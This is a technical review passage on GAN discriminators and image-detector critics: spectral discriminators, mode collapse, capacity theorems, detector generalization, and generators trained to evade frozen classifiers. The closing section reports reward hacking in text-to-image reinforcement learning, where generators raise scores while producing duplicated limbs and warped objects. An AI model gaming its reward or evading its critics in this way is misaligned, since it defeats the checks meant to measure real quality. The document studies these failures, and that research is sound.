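The checkerboard would still be easy to detect. Independent random noise of two brightness levels in every pixel typically changes the critic's score by only 0.008, because it doesn't line up with the checkerboard. The checkerboard itself changes the score by 1.7, more than 200 times as much. If no real photograph contained the pattern, the optimal discriminator D∗ would give every image with it the lowest score, whereas a critic with limited slope would detect the pattern but lower the score by only 1.7.

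A generator gains even less by fixing the checkerboard when it has larger faults. Suppose it also makes every image too bright by about nine levels, a shift of length 15. The two patterns are at right angles, so the total distance is √(15² + 1.7²), or about 15.1. Removing the checkerboard would now reduce that distance by only 0.1, while correcting the brightness would reduce it by more than 13.

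Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 with a different loss, the logistic loss of the original GAN, plus a term called R1 that discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply around real images. R1 sets no fixed limit on the slope, so the figures above don't apply to StyleGAN2. But they illustrate how smoothness constraints can affect a critic, and make it plausible that StyleGAN2's discriminator could detect a faint pattern while penalizing the generator only slightly for it.

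### Adding a critic for the spectrum

If the ordinary discriminator penalizes errors in the spectrum too weakly, a second one could penalize them directly. In *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, Jung and Keuper (2020) designed a discriminator that does this. It computes an image's Fourier transform, averages it over all directions, and passes the resulting curve through a single layer. For a 1024×1024 image, that layer has only 726 parameters. Even a very small critic can detect these errors if it receives the image in a form where they stand out.

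Schwarz and colleagues first tried the spectral discriminator on their canvases. The spectra improved greatly, but the images mostly did not, since very different images can have the same averaged spectrum. When they instead gave a fully connected critic the whole Fourier transform, without averaging over directions, the match on faces rose to between 46 and 54 decibels, compared with between 26 and 32 for the averaged version. This critic again works only for small images, and a convolutional version lost the advantage.

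They then added the spectral discriminator to complete GANs, training a reduced Progressive GAN from scratch and further training finished StyleGAN2 models. The table shows the accuracy of the two-number classifier, where 50% is chance level.

| Generator and images | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces, 64×64 | 72% | 62% | 31.0 | 31.0 |
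| Progressive GAN, cats, 128×128 | 88% | 62% | 106.1 | 114.6 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, 256×256 | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| StyleGAN2, dogs, 512×512 | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 1024×1024 | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The classifier's accuracy fell in every case, but FID got worse in four of the five. Each accuracy was measured on only 200 test images, so a gap of a few points, such as the one for StyleGAN2's faces, could be partly due to chance. The StyleGAN2 models also had little time to adapt, since their extra training covered 2.5 million images, compared with 25 million for the original training on faces.

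Jung and Keuper had reported better results, with realistic spectra and no loss in FID. They worked with smaller images and averaged spectra differently, taking the logarithm of each image's spectrum first. This gives less weight to images with a very large excess. Schwarz and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's peak at the highest frequencies was pronounced only when they averaged before taking the logarithm.

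Chen and colleagues had tried a gentler remedy, a spectral classifier that makes images with unrealistic spectra count for more in training. The ordinary discriminator still determines how the generator should change them. With StyleGAN, they reported a better FID and spectra closer to the real ones, except at the most extreme frequencies. In Schwarz and colleagues' tests on Progressive GAN, the same method barely changed accuracy on faces (73%, against 72% without it) but lowered it from 88% to 77% on cats. Their explanation is that giving an image more weight does not make the discriminator more sensitive to small changes in it.

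StyleGAN2 improved most on dogs, but the generator corrected its spectrum mainly by changing the backgrounds, which now contained visible artifacts. The spectral discriminator receives a curve that does not show where in the picture the detail lies, so a suitable texture behind the dog can pass as well as more realistic fur. The face images did not develop these background artifacts, but they also kept most of their excess at the highest frequencies.

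## Missing variety in GAN samples: what a critic of limited capacity cannot see

A GAN can fail even when every picture it produces looks right. A generator trained on photographs of thousands of people may produce only a limited set of faces. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of the real distribution that the generator leaves out. The fault is systematic because it affects the generator's whole output, but nobody will find it by looking at one picture at a time.

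The optimal discriminator D∗ would detect the missing variety. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely real faces, and the generator produces only 100,000 of them, all equally often. Each of those faces is ten million times as likely among generated images as among real ones, so D∗ gives it a value of about one in ten million. To match this, an actual discriminator would have to recognise 100,000 particular faces that have nothing else in common, whereas it can detect a checkerboard pattern without recognising particular images.

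### A list of images that passes for the whole distribution

Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator of limited size can't keep a long enough list. Take a Wasserstein GAN whose discriminator has p parameters and gives scores between 0 and 1, so that what counts is the gap between its average scores for real and generated images. Now pick m real images at random and let a generator output only these, all equally often. If

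m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no setting of the discriminator's parameters achieves a gap larger than ε. Here c is a constant, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the parameters change. The logarithm grows slowly, so a list of roughly p/ε² images is enough to pass for the full distribution. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from p.

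The proof starts with a single discriminator, chosen before anyone draws the m images. Its average score on them is an ordinary sample average, as in an opinion poll, and the chance that it misses the true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). But the discriminator in a GAN adapts to the generator, so the bound has to hold for every possible setting at once. There are infinitely many settings, but similar parameters give similar scores, so a finite grid of settings can stand in for all of them. If ten values per parameter made a fine enough grid, it would contain 10^p settings, and the chance that any of them misses would be at most

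10^p · 2e^(−2mε²)

Since 10^p is about e^(2.3p), this chance becomes tiny once m is somewhat larger than 1.15p/ε². The proof needs a finer grid, which adds the logarithm.

The theorem shows that a generator with little variety can score almost perfectly. It doesn't show that training produces such a generator, and Arora and colleagues point out that a simple algorithm may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. But better training may not be enough. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an optimal generator in the GAN game may not have learned the distribution. The argument uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a random string.

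### Counting faces with the birthday problem

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same principle to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. If it has N equally likely images, a batch of s contains about s²/2 pairs, and the chance of at least one duplicate is about

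1 − e^(−s²/2N)

This chance is one half when s²/2N equals ln 2, or 0.693, which gives N = s²/1.386.

For each batch of generated images, Arora and Zhang used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, then checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. They tested DCGAN, a widely used early design, after training it on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. The formula therefore gives about 400²/1.386, or 115,000, distinct faces. Arora and Zhang used the simpler estimate s², which gives 160,000. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, reasonably close to the 83% that the formula predicts for 115,000 faces.

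The generator could therefore produce fewer distinct faces than there were photographs in its training set. It was not copying those photographs, since the ones closest to the duplicates differed from them. A common check for GANs, which compares generated images with the training set, would not have revealed the lack of variety.

Arora and Zhang also found much less variety in some classes of images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 6,000 in each of ten classes. For cars and frogs, a batch of 50 generated images had a better-than-even chance of containing a duplicate, which implies only about 1,800 distinct images. Aeroplanes and ships needed batches of 500, which implies about 180,000.

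The formula assumes that all images are equally likely. If a single image made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would probably contain it at least twice, however varied the rest was. Such an imbalance would itself be a fault. Something similar happened with pictures of bedrooms, where 43 of 900 samples had the same pattern of noise, but even the most similar clean pictures didn't resemble each other.

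A bigger weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. CelebA covers only about 11,000 people, so 400 of its real photographs would almost certainly include two of the same person in different poses, and those shouldn't count. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* applied the test to a GAN that simulates particle detector readings, and identified this choice as the method's main limitation. With one definition, the GAN had about 400 distinct outputs and the standard simulation had over 4,000. The tenfold difference is probably more trustworthy than either count. The equivalent for faces would be to run the test on real photographs too.

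The published estimates also changed in the later version of the study, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* by Arora, Risteski and Zhang. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), that version gave estimates of 640,000 and 1 million images for the GANs it tested. The lower figure is four times the original estimate for DCGAN.

### Larger discriminators and more varied images

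If limited capacity causes the missing variety, a larger discriminator should reduce the problem. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs that differed only in the size of the discriminator, using eight sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. Arora and Zhang called this a crude first test and suggested that further gains might require more layers as well as wider ones.

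The growth fits the theorem, but DCGAN produced far fewer distinct images than the theorem's guarantee requires. Judging by the layer widths, one of the mid-sized discriminators had more than a million parameters. The gap in average scores can't exceed 1, so even with ε = 1 the theorem requires a list of over a million images to guarantee anything. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a discriminator of that size could have detected the missing faces. Perhaps training uses only a small part of the capacity that the parameter count suggests, in which case a larger discriminator would still help. Or the larger discriminators may have improved training in some other way.

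Variety did not depend only on the discriminator's size. A GAN called ALI had a discriminator about as large as DCGAN's, but it took a batch of 1,000 of its faces to have an even chance of a duplicate, which implies about 720,000 distinct faces. ALI adds an encoder, a network that turns an image back into random numbers, and its discriminator judges each image together with its numbers.

ALI's training objective doesn't require this extra variety. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, imagined photographs in which every hundredth pixel is random noise, too sparse for anyone to notice. An encoder could copy out those pixels and ignore the rest of the picture. A generator could memorise a list of photographs, divide the possible random inputs among them, and write each input into the noisy pixels. They proved that a discriminator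 of limited size can't distinguish this pair of networks from a pair that has learned the whole distribution. ALI's better result must therefore have come from how its training happened to go.

*PacGAN* (2017) gives the discriminator several images at once. Suppose one generator never produces a fifth of the real images and makes the others 1.25 times as likely as they should be. A second generator produces every image, but makes half of them 1.4 times as likely as they should be and the other half 0.6 times. For both generators, the probability that a yes-or-no test on a single image answers yes can differ by at most 0.2 between real and generated images. For a test on a pair of images, the maximum difference is 0.36 for the first generator and 0.24 for the second. Judging pairs therefore penalizes missing images more than uneven frequencies, and it also lets the discriminator detect when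 two images in a pair are alike.

### Why more power is not always better

A more powerful discriminator can detect more missing images, but it can also find differences that exist only in its samples. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the set of possible discriminators must be large enough to include one that responds to any given real difference, but small enough that the gap a discriminator finds on the training images is close to the gap on new ones.

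Zhang and colleagues proved that even discriminators with a single neuron meet the first requirement. Such a discriminator computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. If every such neuron had the same average on real and generated images, so would every weighted sum of neurons. Those sums can approximate any continuous function, so the two distributions would have to be identical.

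Some neuron's average therefore changes whenever a generator leaves anything out, but the change may be tiny. This is compatible with the capacity theorem, which limits the gap to at most ε but doesn't require it to be zero. A weak discriminator may thus respond to missing variety, but so slightly that the generator gains almost nothing by adding the missing images.

Very powerful discriminators have trouble with the second requirement, since they can tell two finite samples apart even when both come from the same distribution. Arora and colleagues showed that the exact Wasserstein distance has the same problem. In high dimensions, the distance between two samples from the same Gaussian exceeds 1 with high probability, unless the samples are exponentially large.

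### Discriminators designed for one family of generators

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) proposed a solution to this dilemma in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*. A discriminator only has to distinguish the distributions that a particular family of generators can produce, not all possible ones, and a network of moderate size may be able to do that.

The main example is a family of invertible generators, in which each image comes from exactly one list of random numbers. A network can work out how likely an image is by running the generator backwards to recover the random numbers and calculating how likely those are. It then corrects for how much the generator stretches or squeezes the space around that point. For a generator with ℓ layers that turns d random numbers into d pixel values, this takes at most ℓ + 1 layers and a number of parameters proportional to ℓd²,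 which is about the size of the generator.

Subtracting two such calculations gives log[p_data(x)/p_gen(x)], the ratio that the optimal GAN discriminator contains. Let W_F be the largest gap in average score that a discriminator of this kind can find, and let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. Bai and colleagues proved that, up to a factor that depends on the networks,

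W₁² ≤ W_F

If the gap is small, the two distributions must be close, and the generator can't have left out much. The number of training images needed for a reliable measurement grows only as a power of d, not exponentially.

This doesn't contradict the capacity theorem, because the generator in that theorem produces only images from a fixed list. An invertible generator can't be restricted to such a list, since it turns different random inputs into different images.

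The guarantee assumes that the real data could have come from the same family of generators, which is unlikely for photographs. Bai and colleagues take earlier experiments as a sign that an invertible network can't generate real data. They also proved a weaker guarantee for generators that take in fewer random numbers than the number of pixels they output, which is closer to how image GANs work.

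In their experiments on simulated data, such as points on a circle or a spiral, the gap found by a newly trained discriminator closely followed the true distance, even when the discriminator was an ordinary network rather than a specially designed one. They conjectured that real GANs lack variety because training stops short of the best solution, not because the discriminator is too weak. As support, they noted that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's images from real ones, as Arjovsky and Bottou also found with discriminators trained from scratch. But such a discriminator may rely on a visible or spectral artifact, so its success doesn't show that it has detected missing variety.

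### Memorized photographs in BigGAN

A high-capacity discriminator can fail in the opposite way, by memorizing the real images. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a GAN called BigGAN on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The discriminator for 128×128-pixel images had 88 million parameters. Its loss fell towards zero during training, so they tested it on photographs outside the training set. It was over 98% accurate on the training photographs but only 50–55% accurate on the new ones. The researchers concluded that it was memorizing the training set, and considered this acceptable because its role is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalize.

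An accuracy near 50% is odd for a discriminator that memorizes. If it accepted only the photographs it was trained on, it should reject nearly all new ones and score close to 0%, whereas a discriminator that had learned what real photographs have in common should accept most of them.

In a LessWrong discussion titled *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, participants proposed several explanations for how a discriminator behaves on images it wasn't trained on. The person who raised the puzzle first suggested that the discriminator might generalize surprisingly well for a network that had memorized its data. Someone replied that 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip, so it doesn't generalize at all. The first person then suggested that the network's output is meaningless for images unlike those it trained on. Another participant suggested that the discriminator rejects generated images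 that fall in a fuzzy region around each training photograph. On this view, the generator keeps approaching the photographs but can't settle on them, and it learns to produce plausible new images along the way.

How to interpret the 50–55% depends on which images it covers. The description by Brock and colleagues suggests that it covers only real photographs. If so, chance is the wrong baseline. With a loss near zero, the discriminator must have rejected almost all generated images, yet it accepted about half of the unfamiliar photographs, so it would have learned something general about real photographs. If the figure instead averages over equal numbers of real and generated images, a discriminator that rejected everything outside its training set would score exactly 50%, and the result would no longer be puzzling. Separate results for new photographs and generated images would show which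 reading is correct.

The discriminator was still useful despite its memorization. BigGAN's images were visibly different from the closest training photographs, so the generator had not learned to copy them. Using a smaller discriminator, or randomly switching off some of its units during training, should have reduced memorization, but both made the results worse.

The discriminator was useful only while it kept learning. When Brock and colleagues froze it partway through training, the generator immediately began to exploit it and collapsed. The discriminator's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. When they froze the generator instead, the discriminator remained stable.

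Training on ImageNet also tended to end in a sudden collapse of image quality, even with both networks learning, but training on a collection of 292 million photographs stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates. At 2,048 images per update, 500,000 updates cover that collection only about three and a half times, which leaves little opportunity to memorize it. Memorization may therefore contribute to the collapse on ImageNet, but the larger collection also differed in content, and the participants in the LessWrong discussion knew of no accuracy test for discriminators trained on it.

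BigGAN's realistic images were also a poor substitute for real ones as training data. *Seeing Is Not Necessarily Believing* trained image classifiers on BigGAN's output alone and tested them on real photographs. Their first guesses were wrong 120% more often than those of classifiers trained on real images. Missing variety or unrealistic detail could explain this. Neither FID nor the Inception Score, another common measure of image quality, predicted how accurate the classifiers would be. The Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class, so producing only one perfect picture of each kind of dog would not lower a GAN's score.

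## Detectors that catch what the discriminator left: co-adaptation and shared architecture

A generator can train against a discriminator for a week and still produce images that a new classifier easily recognises as generated. Arjovsky and Bottou froze the generator of a small GAN and found that it could not fool a discriminator trained from scratch. The new discriminator might have learned only the quirks of that one generator. If new classifiers instead learn faults that many generators share, GAN training must repeatedly leave the same faults behind.

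### One detector for many generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a classifier only on real photographs and Progressive GAN images, then tested it on images from ten other kinds of model. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. They scored it by average precision, which measures how well it ranks generated images above real ones (100% is perfect and 50% is chance). It scored 99.6% on StyleGAN and 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote up their study. It scored lower on BigGAN (84.5%) and on a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs (70.5%).

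Some of the ten models were trained without a discriminator, and the classifier still scored over 98% on two of them. The shared faults therefore can't all come from adversarial training. Every model in the main test builds images with convolutions and upsampling, so their shared architecture is a likelier source.

The highest-frequency patterns probably explain only part of the result. Blurring or compressing an image removes much of its finest detail, but the classifier still ranked Progressive GAN's images perfectly afterwards. Its scores were also largely unrelated to how good the images looked, except for a weak relationship in two of the models.

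### Why a co-trained discriminator falls behind

A new classifier trained on a frozen generator's images has an easier task than the discriminator had. The generator keeps producing the same kinds of images, so the classifier can train until it stops improving. A discriminator typically gets one small update before the generator changes, and the new images may no longer contain the faults it has just learned to detect.

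The discriminator may also forget what it learned earlier. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they train on new ones, and a discriminator trains only on the generator's latest images. Once the discriminator has forgotten a fault, the generator can produce it again.

*Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) measured forgetting by testing how well a discriminator's internal features could classify images. Accuracy rose during training and then fell, unless the discriminator was also trained to predict an image's rotation. This test measures features related to image content, so it is only indirect evidence that discriminators forget artifacts.

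Training the discriminator for longer at each step would bring back the problem that Arjovsky and Bottou described, in which the generator's updates shrink towards zero. If the discriminator's output and gradient stay within a small distance ε of those of a perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original GAN loss is smaller than

M · ε/(1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the images respond to changes in the generator's weights. With ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 1% of M.

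A new classifier can show that an artifact exists, but not why it survived training. The discriminator may have failed to detect it or penalized it too lightly, or the generator may have been unable to stop producing it. Training new generators against the classifier narrows down the cause.

### Five rounds of generators and classifiers

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) trained a pool of StyleGAN2s on 70,000 photographs of faces, each from a different random starting point. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers to tell real photographs from the output of 15 of these generators, and tested the classifiers on other generators from the pool. Images from a single generator were not enough to train a reliable classifier, which suggests that each StyleGAN2 has some artifacts of its own. Using 15 generators pushed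 the classifiers towards the artifacts they had in common.

In the next round, they trained new generators from scratch with the loss

−log D(G(z)) − φ Σ log C_j(G(z))

Here D is the ordinary discriminator, which trains alongside the generator. Each C_j is a frozen classifier from an earlier round j that outputs the estimated probability that an image is real. The weight φ was 0.001, so a classifier that gives an image a 1% chance of being real adds only about 0.005 to the loss, whereas a discriminator that outputs 50% adds 0.69. New classifiers then learned to detect the new generators' images, and the process continued for five rounds.

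The table shows the percentage of generated images that each round's classifiers caught. All the classifiers accepted at least 95% of real photographs.

| Classifiers | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images | Round 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 2 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 3 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
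| Round 4 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 5 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
| FID of the images | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

Even classifiers that had not been used to train the generators caught very few images from later rounds. Generators that learned to fool one ResNet-50 could therefore fool the others.

FID stayed near 37 across rounds, and the images looked no worse. Schwarz and colleagues measured a far lower FID, 2.8, for StyleGAN2's faces. FID depends on how many images researchers compare and how they prepare them, so the comparison between rounds is more informative than the level.

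StyleGAN2 could therefore generate images without the first-round artifacts, whereas StyleGAN needed the blob. New generators trained with a very small penalty avoided the first-round artifacts. According to Pathak and Dufour's supplement, even a fully trained generator soon switched to the second-round artifacts when its training resumed with a classifier in the loss. The ordinary discriminator had penalized the first-round artifacts too weakly or not at all, but the experiment can't show which.

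It also doesn't show that StyleGAN2 can produce images without artifacts, because the generators exchanged one set for another. Second-round classifiers caught 0.0% of first-round images. If the second-round generators had only lost some of the old artifacts, the ones that remained would also appear in first-round images, and the second-round classifiers should have caught those images. The new generators must have acquired something the old ones lacked, possibly a pattern that first-round classifiers treated as a sign of a real photograph.

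Classifiers trained on 15 of the independent generators caught 99.6% of the images from others, so the generators must have acquired largely the same new artifacts. Pathak and Dufour concluded that StyleGAN2 is more prone to some artifacts than others, in a kind of ranking, so that when one set is penalized, training leads predictably to the next.

By the fifth round, the classifiers caught only 86% of images. Pathak and Dufour suggest that the generators may have begun to diverge, but the drop could also mean that the remaining artifacts were harder to learn. Testing the classifiers on new images from their own 15 generators would help distinguish these explanations. If divergence were the only cause, accuracy on those images would still be high.

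In another version of the experiment, generators had to fool only a classifier from the previous round. They then alternated between two sets of artifacts, and a classifier from two rounds earlier could detect the artifacts again. Forgetting in a discriminator could cause the same kind of cycle, but it didn't here, because each classifier started from scratch and never trained on the older images. Keeping a classifier from every earlier round in the loss prevented the old artifacts from returning, much as older answers stabilised Ma and colleagues' language-model discriminator.

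### Classifiers with a different architecture

Pathak and Dufour also tested whether generators that fool one kind of classifier can fool another. They added Inception-v3, which is about as large as ResNet-50 but has a different internal structure, and the much smaller MobileNetV2. For each architecture, they trained ten generators, each against a different classifier, then tested them on ten unseen classifiers of each kind. The table shows the average percentage of generated images caught, with the standard deviation.

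| Unseen classifiers | Generators trained against ResNet-50 | Generators trained against Inception-v3 | Generators trained against MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% ± 2 | 74% ± 12 | 50% ± 39 |
| Inception-v3 | 51% ± 25 | 16% ± 26 | 53% ± 34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% ± 17 | 36% ± 16 | 41% ± 38 |

A second ResNet-50 would have been almost useless for checking generators trained against one ResNet-50, but Inception-v3 still caught about half of their images. Pathak and Dufour infer that the artifacts a classifier learns depend strongly on its architecture, and that the two larger architectures learn largely different artifacts.

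The same figures also suggest considerable overlap in the artifacts the detectors rely on. All three architectures detected ordinary StyleGAN2 images with very high accuracy. If ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 had relied on entirely separate artifacts, training against ResNet-50 should have left Inception-v3's accuracy close to 100%. Using Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2 together would help, but about a third of the images (0.49 × 0.69) would still get past both if their errors were independent, and more would if the two tended to miss the same images.

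These ResNet-50 classifiers were trained from scratch, so they shared only their architecture and data. Language reward models often also share a pretraining run, which could make their errors even more similar.

Architecture may also explain why independently trained StyleGAN2s have the same artifacts. Their discriminators all had the same design, so if architecture determines which artifacts a network learns to detect, they should tend to miss the same ones. But the generators also shared a design and a dataset, and Wang and colleagues' detector worked on models that never had a discriminator. Training the same generator with several kinds of discriminator would show how much the discriminator's design contributes.

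### Clusters among small classifiers

Generators trained against one MobileNetV2 classifier fooled unseen MobileNetV2 classifiers only about half the time. To find out why, Pathak and Dufour trained one generator against each of ten MobileNetV2 classifiers and tested every generator on all ten.

The classifiers formed clusters. Within one cluster of six, each classifier caught at most 22% of the images from generators trained against the others. But these six caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained against either of two other classifiers, which formed a second cluster. The two clusters had apparently learned different artifacts.

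Transfer between classifiers was sometimes one-way. Each classifier in the pair caught only 3% of the images from a generator trained against another classifier. But that other classifier caught 60% and 70% of the images from the two generators trained against the pair. It seems to have learned to detect the artifacts that the pair detects, as well as others.

According to Pathak and Dufour's slides, a generator had to train against about ten MobileNetV2s at once before it could reliably fool unseen ones. So extra copies of this small classifier added protection that extra copies of ResNet-50 did not.

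Pathak and Dufour attribute this difference to capacity. ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters, Inception-v3 has 21.8 million and MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million. They hypothesize that a large network learns most of the artifacts available to it, so any two copies overlap, whereas a small network learns only some of them. The capacity theorem of Arora and colleagues concerns a separate effect, missing variety.

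Three architectures are too few to establish the hypothesis, because they differ in design as well as size. MobileNetV2 still caught 31% of the images from a generator that fooled ResNet-50. If only size mattered, MobileNetV2 would have learned a subset of ResNet-50's artifacts and been fooled too, so Pathak and Dufour give architecture a role as well. Training a single architecture at several sizes would be a cleaner test.

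### A small generator that could not escape

The experiment turned out differently for DCGAN, the early design that Arora and Zhang had also tested. Pathak and Dufour trained a small version on handwritten digits and gave the classifier's term in the loss more and more weight. The DCGAN learned to fool that classifier, but not others trained separately. At higher weights, the digits deteriorated and the output eventually collapsed.

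In this case a critic detected the artifacts and penalized them heavily, yet the generator could not both remove them and draw good digits, possibly because this DCGAN builds images with deconvolution, which Odena and colleagues linked to checkerboard patterns. But the two experiments also differed in their images, classifiers and generator sizes, so they can't show which difference mattered.

The ease with which StyleGAN2 evaded detection may therefore not be typical. The result comes from one collection of faces and involves artifacts so subtle that replacing them left FID unchanged. Pathak and Dufour expect other GANs to behave similarly but did not test this. It might be much harder for a generator to replace a visible fault, such as a badly formed ear, with something a classifier would accept.

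### Detecting images from current models

Wang and colleagues put "for now" in their title because they thought better training might one day make generated images indistinguishable from real ones. Detectors built for older generators often fail on current image models.

*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 published detectors on images from seven recent models, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. Detectors that had reached 91–96% accuracy on an older benchmark scored between 52% and 79%, where 50% is chance. Many classified nearly every image as real. UniFD, for example, correctly classified about 99% of real photographs but detected less than 3% of the images from each model.

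Jiang and colleagues restored much of the detectors' accuracy by retraining them on real images and images from one recent model, Qwen-Image. UniFD rose from 50% to 79%, and another detector, LTD, from 56% to 93%. One of the seven test models was a newer version of Qwen-Image, but perfect accuracy on that model would have raised LTD's average by only about seven points. Most of LTD's gain therefore came from the other six models, which means current models still share artifacts that a new classifier can learn from one of them.

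The retrained detectors did much worse on real photographs in which an AI model had replaced or removed a single object. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to real and edited images, was 52% to 63%. Most of each edited image is still a photograph, so a detector trained on fully generated images has little generated content to detect.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports better results for a detector called FOX. On 14 generators released after December 2024, it had an average AUC of 93.4%, compared with 88.8% for the best rival trained on the same data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen real one.)

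A detector's accuracy on new images can fall for reasons other than a reduction in artifacts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested four recent detectors that had scored above 90% on two older benchmarks. The detectors' accuracy was only 57–83% on images from GPT Image2 and 72–81% on images from Nano Banana2. But one of them labelled 80.6% of the real photographs of natural scenes as generated. The researchers had shrunk, compressed and slightly blurred all the images to imitate what happens to them online, and this may have lowered accuracy as much as the new generators did.

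### Traces of a shared decoder

Many current generators share a component that leaves a trace in every image. In latent diffusion models, this is the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns a compressed picture into pixels. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) compared images with copies made by passing them through such an autoencoder. An image that already came out of the decoder changes very little, while a real photograph changes more.

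Pandey measured the change with a pretrained image-recognition network and set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 5% of real photographs. The test caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's exact decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version of that decoder. So even a small difference in weights can hide most of this trace when the architecture is the same.

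The study also varied the classifiers' training images and which layers of a pretrained network they read. Classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of autoencoder copies of real photographs, so they had learned little about the decoder's trace. Classifiers trained on such copies flagged 50% when they read the network's last layer and 98% when they read its middle layers. Every copy contained the trace, and the large differences in detection came from the training images and the choice of layer. This evidence is more controlled than the comparison of three architectures because all the classifiers used the same pretrained network.

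High accuracy can also come from a flaw in the test. In Chameleon, a popular benchmark of images collected from the web, Pandey found that every real image is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A classifier could separate the two groups by width alone, without learning anything about image generation. Processing, by contrast, can hide the traces that generation leaves. Resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the scores of Pandey's trained detectors by 19–27 points.

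### Training a current model against frozen detectors

In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried something close to one round of Pathak and Dufour's experiment on a modern image model, FLUX.1-dev. They used two frozen detectors as critics, one for visible faults such as oily skin and one for subtler traces. A third score measured how well the picture matched its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce images with high combined scores.

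These images became visibly more realistic, unlike StyleGAN2's, whose artifacts changed without any change in quality. Ye and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5 pairs of one generated and one real image and had it choose the more realistic one. It chose the generated image in 13% of the pairs before training and in 43% afterwards.

The researchers also kept a detector called Effort out of training. The average probability it gave to an image being real rose from 15% to 32%, and to 38% when a language model also rewrote the prompts. They take this as evidence that the model learned realism in general rather than just exploiting the two detectors in its reward. Without rewritten prompts, the average from the detector for subtler traces rose about as much as Effort's, from 21% to 38%. Fooling one detector therefore carried over to another more fully than it did from ResNet-50s to Inception-v3s.

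The trained model's images may have scored almost as well on Effort as real photographs would, even though a score of 32% seems to mean that Effort still recognised most of them as generated. When Jiang and colleagues tested Effort on their own collection of real photographs, it accepted only 38–41% of them as real. The comparison is inexact because the two measures differ and the photographs came from different sources. Running Effort on the real photographs in Ye and colleagues' benchmark would show how many detectable artifacts were left.

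## Distorted bodies and objects: image reward models that score artifacts as well as clean pictures

Image generators trained on another model's scores often produce errors such as a third arm, which people notice far more easily than the faint traces in StyleGAN2's faces. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with four different rewards. Each time, its score rose while its pictures contained duplicated limbs, warped objects and merged figures. They then tested the critics on clean and flawed pictures, and several did no better than guessing.

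### Training an image generator on scores

Developers use three main kinds of critic for this. A preference model predicts which picture people would choose. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced a popular one, usually called HPS, by taking a network that matches pictures with captions and training it further on 798,090 human choices between pairs of images. An object detector checks whether the picture contains the things named in the prompt. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can rate a picture or answer questions about it.

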